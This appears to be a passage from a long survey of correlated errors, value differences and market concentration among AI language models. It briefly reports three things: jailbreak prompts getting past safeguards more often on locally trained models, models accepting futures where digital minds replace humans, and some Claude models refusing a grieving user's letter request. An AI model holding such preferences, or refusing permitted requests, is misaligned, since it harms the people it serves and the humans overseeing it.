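In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied four null models to HELM and Hugging Face data: versions of the baselines from Kim's and Goel's teams, item response theory with equal difficulty for all questions, and full item response theory, which lets difficulty vary. Correlations between the AI models were strong under the first three but much smaller under the fourth, where some were slightly negative.

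Difficulty affects Kim and colleagues' measure in a different way, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. What matters there is whether one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and models that get it wrong choose Sydney 80% of the time, Melbourne 10% and Perth 10%. Two such models, answering independently, would give the same wrong answer with probability

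$$0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66,$$

which is about twice the rate from random guessing and above HELM's average of 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such differences between wrong answers. Jo and colleagues allow for them by treating each answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty.

It is debatable whether a null model should adjust for how tempting a wrong answer is. Models might name Sydney as Australia's capital because anyone could make that mistake, or because they all learned from web pages that mention Sydney more often than Canberra. In the second case, the shared training data made the question hard, so adjusting for difficulty would also remove some of the monoculture that the researchers wanted to measure.

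### A null model can explain any correlation

Jo and colleagues prove that every pattern of agreement has a null model that accounts for it. Suppose two models never disagree, and both get the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. A null model could divide the questions into two kinds, those that both models always get right and those that both always get wrong. Once the kind of question is fixed, each model's result is certain, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The models therefore count as independent under the formal definition, even though their results look completely dependent.

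The proof extends this to any number of models by treating each possible pattern of right and wrong answers as its own kind of question, which requires at most $2^m$ kinds for $m$ models. This null model fits the data perfectly but explains nothing. Less extreme null models have a similar effect. As Jo and colleagues let models have more separate kinds of ability, the unexplained correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero.

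Researchers therefore cannot tell from data alone whether models are too alike. Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance which sources of agreement to treat as normal, and explain why. They recommend then trying several reasonable null models and investigating any that give different results.

### How a monoculture can hide itself

The correlations in the first experiment may be low because the models are independent apart from the effects of difficulty, or because they are so alike that their shared errors look like difficulty. If every model in a sample answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the method would classify the question as extremely hard, and the data would contain no sign of a common cause. The sample would need to include a different sort of model, one that answers "Canberra", to show that the question is hard only for some models.

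The second experiment showed this with HELM data and with predictions from US census records. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models appeared unrelated, even though they probably share designs and training data. As they added other companies' models and re-estimated difficulty, correlations appeared among the same OpenAI models.

In the census test, which gave the researchers more control, they trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the researchers analyzed only the random forests, these models looked uncorrelated. Their similarity became visible after the researchers added models of two other types and then 25 artificial models with random results.

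Jo and colleagues draw no conclusion about monoculture from the HELM data, because its models may be too uniform to reveal what they share. They conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability, these models formed two clusters, which tended to match the models' developers and families rather than their overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects.

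### Conclusions that survive the challenge

The cause of shared errors makes little difference to someone who uses a second model as a check. In the example with easy and hard questions, each model is wrong 20% of the time overall. But if the first model is wrong, the question must be hard, so the second model has a 40% chance of being wrong too. The check therefore fails twice as often as someone would expect from the 20% error rate, even though the models share nothing. Kim and colleagues' warning against relying on agreement between models holds under any null model.

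Their finding that models from the same company or with the same architecture are more alike is also fairly well supported. Related and unrelated pairs answered the same questions, so question difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The Hugging Face clusters also fit this pattern.

It is less certain that models come to share more mistakes as they improve. A very accurate model fails mainly on the hardest questions, where other accurate models fail too. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues judged that difficulty was not a significant confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo and colleagues used a stricter test, which estimates a separate difficulty for every question.

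Controlling for difficulty does not always remove the correlation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Among one group of similarly performing models, the average correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 after the researchers controlled for each question's average deviation.

### Shared errors in estimates and facts

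Numerical estimates offer another test, because their errors have a direction and a size. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, or rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values and removed errors linked to the size of the true answer.

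Averaging all 15 models' estimates barely reduced the typical error, whereas it would have cut it to about a quarter if the models' errors had been independent. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but dropping those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

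A test on obscure facts found a similar result, though its answer key is less reliable. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) asked four models from different companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If the models had erred independently and at the same rate on every question, each would have needed to get 49% of the questions wrong to share that many errors.

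However, 44% of those errors concerned whether a script was used for religion, and in most of the shared errors, the models answered "yes" where Fukui's own database had "no". Some of these answers may reflect a broader idea of religious use rather than a factual mistake. Without the religion questions, 97 shared errors remained, and wrong "yes" answers still outnumbered wrong "no" answers.

### Forecasts and their influence on people

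Averaging many people's forecasts works well when their errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models' errors are independent, using 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every event. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

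The models may have already known some outcomes, because the questions closed between 2019 and 2025 and the training data could have included the results. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and 27.1% of the questions met this test. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.77 for the full set. The filter would miss a leak that only one or two models had learned from, and it also removes questions that were just easy to predict.

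The definition of error creates a larger problem, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and whose forecasts vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.01. The correlation between the forecasters' errors is then

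$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.01} \approx 0.96,$$

although their forecasts have nothing in common. Spiro compares the models' figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters, but those come from other research. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions and the same definition of error.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, because unpredictable outcomes alone would not push every model to overestimate.

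Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after the launch. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as predictions usually do when new information arrives. Once Spiro controlled for this, the models' apparent influence was small and not statistically significant.

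The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one Spiro estimated, and he calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy an AI. Less experienced people might be more easily influenced.

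### Decisions about individual people

Even highly correlated models may not all reject the same people. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. It tested for monoculture and for the opposite problem, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models treat the same person differently. According to socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, which contains the study's code, the comparison used models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

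Gorecki and Hardt found some support for both concerns. The models were similar, but people were rarely rejected by all of them and left with no recourse.

Kim and colleagues found more exclusion when they simulated 20 firms filling the same type of job. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But each firm had to turn away three quarters of the applicants, and some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Firms also made their best hires with the newest models, whose accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

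Multiplicity also has drawbacks. Two models that are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no decisions can disagree about up to 40% of people, if they never make a mistake about the same person. An applicant's result may then depend on which model an employer happened to buy. Gorecki and Hardt found that rewording a model's prompt changed some of its predictions, so two employers with the same model could still reach different decisions about the same applicant.

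## Audits of values across companies and countries

Researchers compare models' values by asking questions that have no correct answer. Some of these audits find clear differences between companies' models, while others find that most models favour much the same things.

### Forcing a choice between two values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations in which leading models behave differently. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models write user requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. The researchers then added versions in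 which the user leaned towards one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models answered: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automated step then matched each real response to the closest description. The disagreement on a request $x$ with values $v_1$ and $v_2$ is

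$$D(x) = \max\big(\text{SD of scores for } v_1,\ \text{SD of scores for } v_2\big),$$

where SD is the standard deviation across models. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2, the result is exactly 1.5. If one model scores three points away from eleven that agree, it is only about 0.83, so the measure mostly picks out requests that split the models into camps. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 43,960 such requests.

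On these requests, Claude 4 Opus listed the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, and the researchers sorted them into 26 categories. In many categories, the models differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, and OpenAI's models expressed efficiency and technical excellence. Gemini and Grok both tended to express emotional depth and critical thinking. Business effectiveness did not vary consistently by company, although some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others.

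Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suggest that models from one company resemble each other because they share pretraining data, alignment data or a model specification. The study cannot separate these causes, since a company's models may share all three. A shared specification does not by itself make models act alike. OpenAI trains its models to follow one published specification, yet its five models disagreed strongly with one another on 26,295 requests. One response about whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions stressed fairness, while another stressed the market. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that "no document can anticipate every value that might emerge" in conversation. A lab that wrote many constitutions would therefore still have to check whether its models behaved differently.

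The differences can matter to users. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided case for the best presidential candidate, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. When a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models declined, while most of the other models did not.

The design also limits the conclusions. Google and xAI supplied only one model each, so the evidence that models from the same company resemble each other comes only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude models wrote about two thirds of the requests, and a Claude model described the values in the responses. Most importantly, the researchers selected requests that the models answered differently and then recorded what set each model apart. This method is good for finding differences, but it cannot measure how much the models have in common.

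### American and Chinese models

A company's home country might also shape its models' values. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that found that models tend to reflect the ideologies of both the companies and the countries they come from. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5.

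The study used 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory." Each statement bears on at least one of six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. The same four models labelled what agreeing with each statement implied on those dimensions, and four people checked a sample of the labels. The models were then asked whether they agreed with each statement, and their average score on each dimension could range from −2 to 2.

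Negru and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. The American models, for example, tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. But the main comparison used only statements on which the two groups differed, so it can't show how much their values differ overall.

The table uses all the relevant statements, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. The last column gives the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

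| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Achievement and distinct gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
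| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.14 |

On all six dimensions, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 differ more from each other than the American average differs from the Chinese average. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 differ by more than this national gap on five of the six. In this sample, knowing which company made a model is more informative than knowing which country it comes from.

Negru and colleagues report that Qwen matches Hofstede's description of China, while DeepSeek often does not. They suggest that Qwen may reflect Confucian respect for hierarchy and DeepSeek may reflect socialist equality, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. But if both high and low scores can count as Chinese, almost no result could contradict the claim that Chinese models reflect Chinese values.

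Negru and colleagues report that switching between English and Chinese significantly changed scores in only four of 24 comparisons, two for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek. Each comparison covered one model on one dimension. The test could easily have missed real effects, since only 24 statements concerned long-term orientation. Llama's score for avoiding uncertainty moved from 0.07 in English to −0.30 in Chinese, but this change was not significant.

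Language may matter more when a question directly concerns a model's home country. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) compared how four models rated world leaders. DeepSeek favoured Western leaders but rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese.

### National models and their home cultures

Several governments and companies have promoted "sovereign" models, which domestic developers build with local data as alternatives to the dominant American ones. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models understand their home cultures better. Ten models answered 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares the best-scoring home model for each non-English test with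 OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Test | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o for its home country. The comparison puts the Thai and Nordic models at a disadvantage because they have just 8 billion parameters, but they also did slightly worse than Llama3-8B, the American model their developers built them from. The Nordic model comes from a Swedish institute, so Norway is not strictly its home country. HyperClovaX, however, beat every foreign model except GPT-4o by more than 14 percentage points in Korean.

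Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers and stories without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4o's answers scored 5.0 out of 5 for fit with Norwegian culture, while the Nordic model's scored 1.8. In Korean, GPT-4o scored higher on answers (4.8 to 4.3), but HyperClovaX scored higher on stories (4.7 to 4.3). With so few raters, differences as small as the Korean ones could easily be due to chance.

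Local training brought some benefits. Typhoon's Thai answers scored 3.0 for fluency, compared with 1.0 for Llama3-8B's. But local training also seems to have weakened safeguards, since prompts designed to get around safety training succeeded two to three times as often against the Thai and Nordic models as against Llama3-8B. This is a problem for Leibo and colleagues' plan to let communities adapt a base model while its provider remains responsible for safety.

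These tests mostly measure cultural knowledge. In one question, the model must pick which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty. A model can answer correctly and still advise a Korean user to skip a family gathering for work, and a national model could fail a history exam and still have values that local people prefer. The results therefore undermine claims that home-grown models know their countries best, but they don't show whether those models share their users' values.

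### Evidence that models share values

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models' values with people's. It tested 106 models, each with 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, and compared them with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of morals and beliefs that began in 1981. It placed both people and models on ten scales from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including security, power, benevolence and stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement).

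Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that advanced models cluster around a narrow, idealised set of values at the edge of the human range. Of the 22 models for which they list detailed results, 20 were further from the global human average than people typically are. The typical distance was 0.527 for people, compared with 0.974 for GPT-5 and 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They also report that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the population of any country. But this compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people. It doesn't show that the models agree with each other, because each model could consistently give a different answer from the rest.

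*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, varying the user's country and language. In one, an eldest child must choose between a job abroad and ageing parents. Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly focused on the group) to 5 (strongly individualist).

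The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than Jeripity Venkata's survey-based scores for the users' countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than its score. All three models gave cautious advice about challenging a manager, so their advice was not individualist in every area of life.

The size of these gaps is doubtful. Jeripity Venkata says that the survey scores run between the ends of each question's answer scale, but several countries score exactly 1 or 5, which would require every respondent to have chosen the same extreme answer. The scores may instead run from the lowest national average to the highest, in which case a 4 from the survey and a 4 from the judges do not mean the same thing.

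The dilemmas also favour individualist replies, because most describe someone who already wants to resist family or social pressure. For example, a wife told to leave her job says she does not want to give up her career. Advice that supports her may reflect a tendency to side with the user as much as individualist values.

Comparing the models with one another avoids the problem with the survey scores, because all three faced the same dilemmas. Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.017 standard deviations. Gemini was less individualist than either by a fairly small margin, about 0.32 standard deviations. Companies whose models differed clearly in Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' scenarios can therefore look the same on a single broad scale.

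When users named their country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), asks models to choose between pairs of prominent people, companies or countries. Questions include which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. It shows results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each pair appears in both orders, and a statistical model turns the choices into strengths $s$, so that the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

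$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}.$$

The dashboard converts these strengths to Elo ratings, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means the model would choose the higher-rated option about 91% of the time.

Phan and colleagues report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". The models could all have the same favourites, though, so finding out whether they differ requires comparing their rankings. The dashboard also leaves out refusals, so if a model often declines to judge politicians, its ranking of them depends on the few choices it made.

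*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a small exploratory test in which models from different families mostly preferred a world with several powers to one that a single AI dominates. Many also accepted futures in which digital minds replace biological humans. The models disagreed more about human authority and about how to enforce a pause in AI development.

### Why the type of test matters

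Two audits that use Schwartz's theory reached almost opposite results. Value Compass, a set of value benchmarks, found that universalism and benevolence ranked near the top for models and stimulation near the bottom. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that stimulation ranked first for nine of the 12 proprietary models. The two audits used different questions and scoring, so a model's top value may depend heavily on the test.

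Questionnaires designed for people can fail when models answer them. For example, people who agree with "I enjoy taking risks" usually disagree with "I avoid risks". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires that compared scores on opposite items like these. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people but from +0.61 to +0.81 among models, so models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. The study attributed 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers to response habits of this kind, compared with 9% to 16% for people. Two models could therefore appear to share values because both tend to agree with whatever they read.

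Forced choices prevent a model from agreeing with everything, but they can exaggerate weak preferences. A model might lean only 51% to 49% towards taking a job abroad over staying to help ageing parents. With randomness turned off, it would choose the job every time and appear firmly committed. In open-ended advice, the same model might suggest taking the job for a year while a sibling helps at home. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier check in which five of six open-ended answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side.

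The order of the options also affects models' answers. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues review, GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. The dashboard reduces this effect by showing each pair in both orders. Didenko and colleagues kept a fixed order in their own benchmark after finding no substantial effect in a pilot. In the 141 items whose options they could classify automatically, the answer that counted towards a model's score came second 129 times, so a tendency to pick the second option would look like a value.

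In their benchmark, 20 models chose between two legitimate actions in 224 situations, sometimes as an adviser and sometimes as an agent acting directly. The models' scores could move by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic, language or randomness changed, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. A claim that one model is more secular than another is therefore more reliable than a claim that either is "70% secular".

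A stable ranking of values may not predict what a model does. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that ranked each model's values twice, once from a questionnaire and once from the model's written responses to situations, and found a median correlation of only 0.04 between the two rankings. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked each model's values using Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' data and found that the rankings predicted behaviour only some of the time. Someone choosing an assistant for family advice would learn more from testing it on requests for family advice than from a general questionnaire.

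### Different companies, shared leanings

Models can differ by company and still share a narrow set of values. Suppose that people's scores for individualism range from 10 to 90, Claude models score between 80 and 84, and OpenAI's models score between 71 and 75. A model's score would show which of the two companies made it, but the models together would still leave out most of the human range. Auditors would miss this if they compared the models only with each other and not with people.

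Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that their six listed GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, were at distances of 0.95 to 1.14 from the human average, while both Claude models were between 0.60 and 0.65. Each GPT model must therefore be at least 0.3 from either Claude model. The researchers also sorted people into five broad types. None of the 22 listed models was closest to the "Curious Idealist" or "Driven Achiever" types, which together include 51% of people. Ten models were closest to the rarest type, the "Dynamic Challenger", which includes 10.5% of people.

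But the same figures do not show one tight cluster. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average and Tencent's Hunyuan 7B was 0.410, so the distance between the two models must be at least

$$1.505 - 0.410 = 1.095.$$

The largest distance between any two countries in the study was 0.484, so some models differ from each other more than any two of those countries do. The study's two-dimensional maps show models packed together, but such maps are designed to keep similar profiles close and can distort longer distances. This does not mean that models are as varied as people, because national averages hide most of the variety among individuals.

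*More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes The Economist, which gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey. Most fell on the secular, self-expressive side of the survey's map, far from most national populations, but they were also far from one another.

In Jeripity Venkata's study, the advice varied less across countries than people's survey scores did. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average advice ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany, while the survey scores for the same nine countries ranged from 1.94 to 4.07. The standard deviation was 0.36 for the advice and 0.64 for the survey. The doubtful rescaling may explain part of the difference, because it could have stretched the survey scores.

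The evidence that models share some leanings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they all hold a single narrow set of values. A user who switches companies may get noticeably different answers when two values conflict, but is less likely to find a model that puts family duty ahead of personal choice.

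## Market records and model family trees

Differences between companies' models matter only to the extent that usage is spread across them. If 95% of requests went to a single model, a hundred others with unusual values would hardly change what people read. Market records show how users, money and downloads are divided among developers, but each kind of record misses part of the market.

### Users, revenue, tokens and downloads

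AI companies often announce how many people use their products, some by the week and others by the month. Suppose 100 million people each open an app on one random day of a 30-day month. The app has 100 million monthly users but only about 23 million in an average week, so one company's monthly figure can't be compared directly with another's weekly figure. User counts also overlap, because someone who uses two assistants is counted as a user of both.

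Revenue gives heavy users more weight, but it misses most use of open-weight models, which people can run without paying the developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributed 80% of usage and 95% of revenue to closed models.

Token counts measure how much text models process. A common source of these counts is OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly use grew from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some later weeks. By mid-2026, according to the Chinese journalist 龙玥 (Long Yue), the six most popular models on the service were all from Chinese companies, and Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. But Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter has a limited group of users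 and that its figures overstate the use of models that are hard to get elsewhere. The figures also leave out conversations in the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

Token shares can change within weeks. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the ten leading open models on OpenRouter each month. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January 2026. A market can therefore be concentrated in any one month and have different leaders a year later.

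Download counts come mainly from Hugging Face and cover only open models. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated software test may download another model every day without anyone reading its output. Small models also dominate the counts. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese business news site, reports from Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%.

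Figures for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, depend heavily on what is counted. The table draws on three studies. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines scientific papers, and Longpre and colleagues cover 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators.

| What the study counts | Period | Qwen's share |
|---|---|---|
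| New models derived from the tracked language models | February 2026 | 69% |
| Open-weight choices in papers that use one model family | 2026 | 50% |
| Downloads of the tracked language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 46% |
| Downloads of newly released models of every kind | August 2024 to August 2025 | 4.6% |

The last figure is low partly because it is older, includes other kinds of models, and counts each repackaged copy of Qwen under the group that repackaged it. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the same downloads.

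### The effective number of providers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the effective number of providers, or how many equal-sized providers would produce the same concentration. If $p_i$ is provider $i$'s share,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Four providers with shares of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% are equivalent to

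$$\frac{1}{0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{0.36} \approx 2.8$$

equal-sized providers. If the first two run the same base model, that model has 80% of the market, and the effective number of base models is

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{0.66} \approx 1.5.$$

The sum of squares is also the chance that two randomly chosen requests go to the same provider or base model. Here, that chance is 36% for providers and 66% for base models.

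Lambert and Brand's figures allow a rough estimate of the effective number of developers for real models. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, and models from the next eight major developers had 71.2 million combined. The effective number of developers was therefore between 1.8 and 2.1, depending on how those eight divided their downloads. Alibaba released a new version of Qwen that month, which may have inflated its share. The figures for December 2025 give a range of 1.9 to 2.7.

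The effective number of companies measures market concentration, not how much their models' values differ. Four companies of equal size count as four even if their models all give the same advice, and a company with the whole market counts as one even if it offers ten models with conflicting constitutions.

Treating every model with the same base as identical is also too crude, because post-training can change a model's answers. A more careful version gives each pair of providers a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

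$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,s_{ij}}.$$

If the two largest providers have a similarity of 0.5 and every other pair has a similarity of 0, the example gives $1/(0.36 + 0.15) \approx 2.0$. But the result depends on what similarity means. Two models could score 0.9 for similarity in their exam mistakes and 0.3 in their advice about family duty.

### Why thousands of derivatives may add little

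A model's family tree records which model each developer started from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a tree in which every model except the original has one parent. In simplified form,

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \text{FT}(\theta_{\text{parent}}, D),$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, $D$ is the new training data and FT is fine-tuning. The child starts with everything its parent learned, and fine-tuning changes only part of that.

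*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes one such family, in which an IBM Granite 3.1 model had 146 descendants across five generations. Only five of its 18 direct children were fine-tuned. The other 13 were quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. These copies let more people run Granite, but they are meant to give the same answers as the original.

A fine-tuned model may differ from its parent on only one task. For example, a hospital might train a copy of Qwen to summarise discharge letters. If a nurse asks that copy whether to report a colleague's mistake, its answer will probably come mostly from Qwen's original training.

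Developers also tend to change models in the same ways. The Hugging Face study found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite result. However, the study compared the models' listed licences, languages, tasks and other labels, so it does not show whether the models behaved alike.

Most derivatives also have few users. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the summer survey, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads.

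Hugging Face and Alibaba give different counts of the models derived from Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, with about 200 more appearing each day. In the same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Neither count measures how many of these models give different answers.

A derivative can still add diversity if its developer deliberately changes its behaviour. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, models tuned for a particular persona gave less conventional answers than the main commercial models. One such model with a million users would matter more for diversity than 10,000 quantised copies of an existing model.

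### Links that family trees miss

Family trees depend on what developers disclose. The method for reconstructing them assumes that researchers have every intermediate model, but a company can adapt a model privately and release the result under a new name. Some developers also merge several models' parameters, so the resulting model has more than one parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used about 3 million recorded links between models, including merges.

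The most important missing link is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model, as the Olmo 3 team did with QwQ-32B and R1. The student can pick up the teacher's tendencies and mistakes without receiving its parameters, so the two can have different architectures and belong to different family trees.

DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its R1 model. Lambert and Brand list 24.7 million downloads for the largest Qwen version and 4.6 million for the largest Llama version. A family tree places these models in two unrelated families, although they had the same teacher.

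Distillation also happens without the teacher's permission. A November 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect answers from leading American models. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to this practice. These findings alone do not show how similar Chinese and American models are.

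Developers may also buy training data from the same suppliers. The House report found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. If two companies hire the same contractor to write example answers, both companies' models may learn that contractor's idea of a polite refusal or a balanced opinion.

Outsiders now have fewer ways to trace these connections. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe.

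### Why developers make similar choices

Training a large model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little by comparison. A company with 100 million customers can spread the cost of training over far more people than a company that serves one small community. This favours one general model over many specialised ones.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes three further pressures. Research on scaling has shown that a model improves predictably with more parameters, data and computing power, so developers put their resources into one large model. Benchmarks rank individual models, and a high rank attracts customers, investors and staff. Many companies also aim to build a single artificial general intelligence that can do everything.

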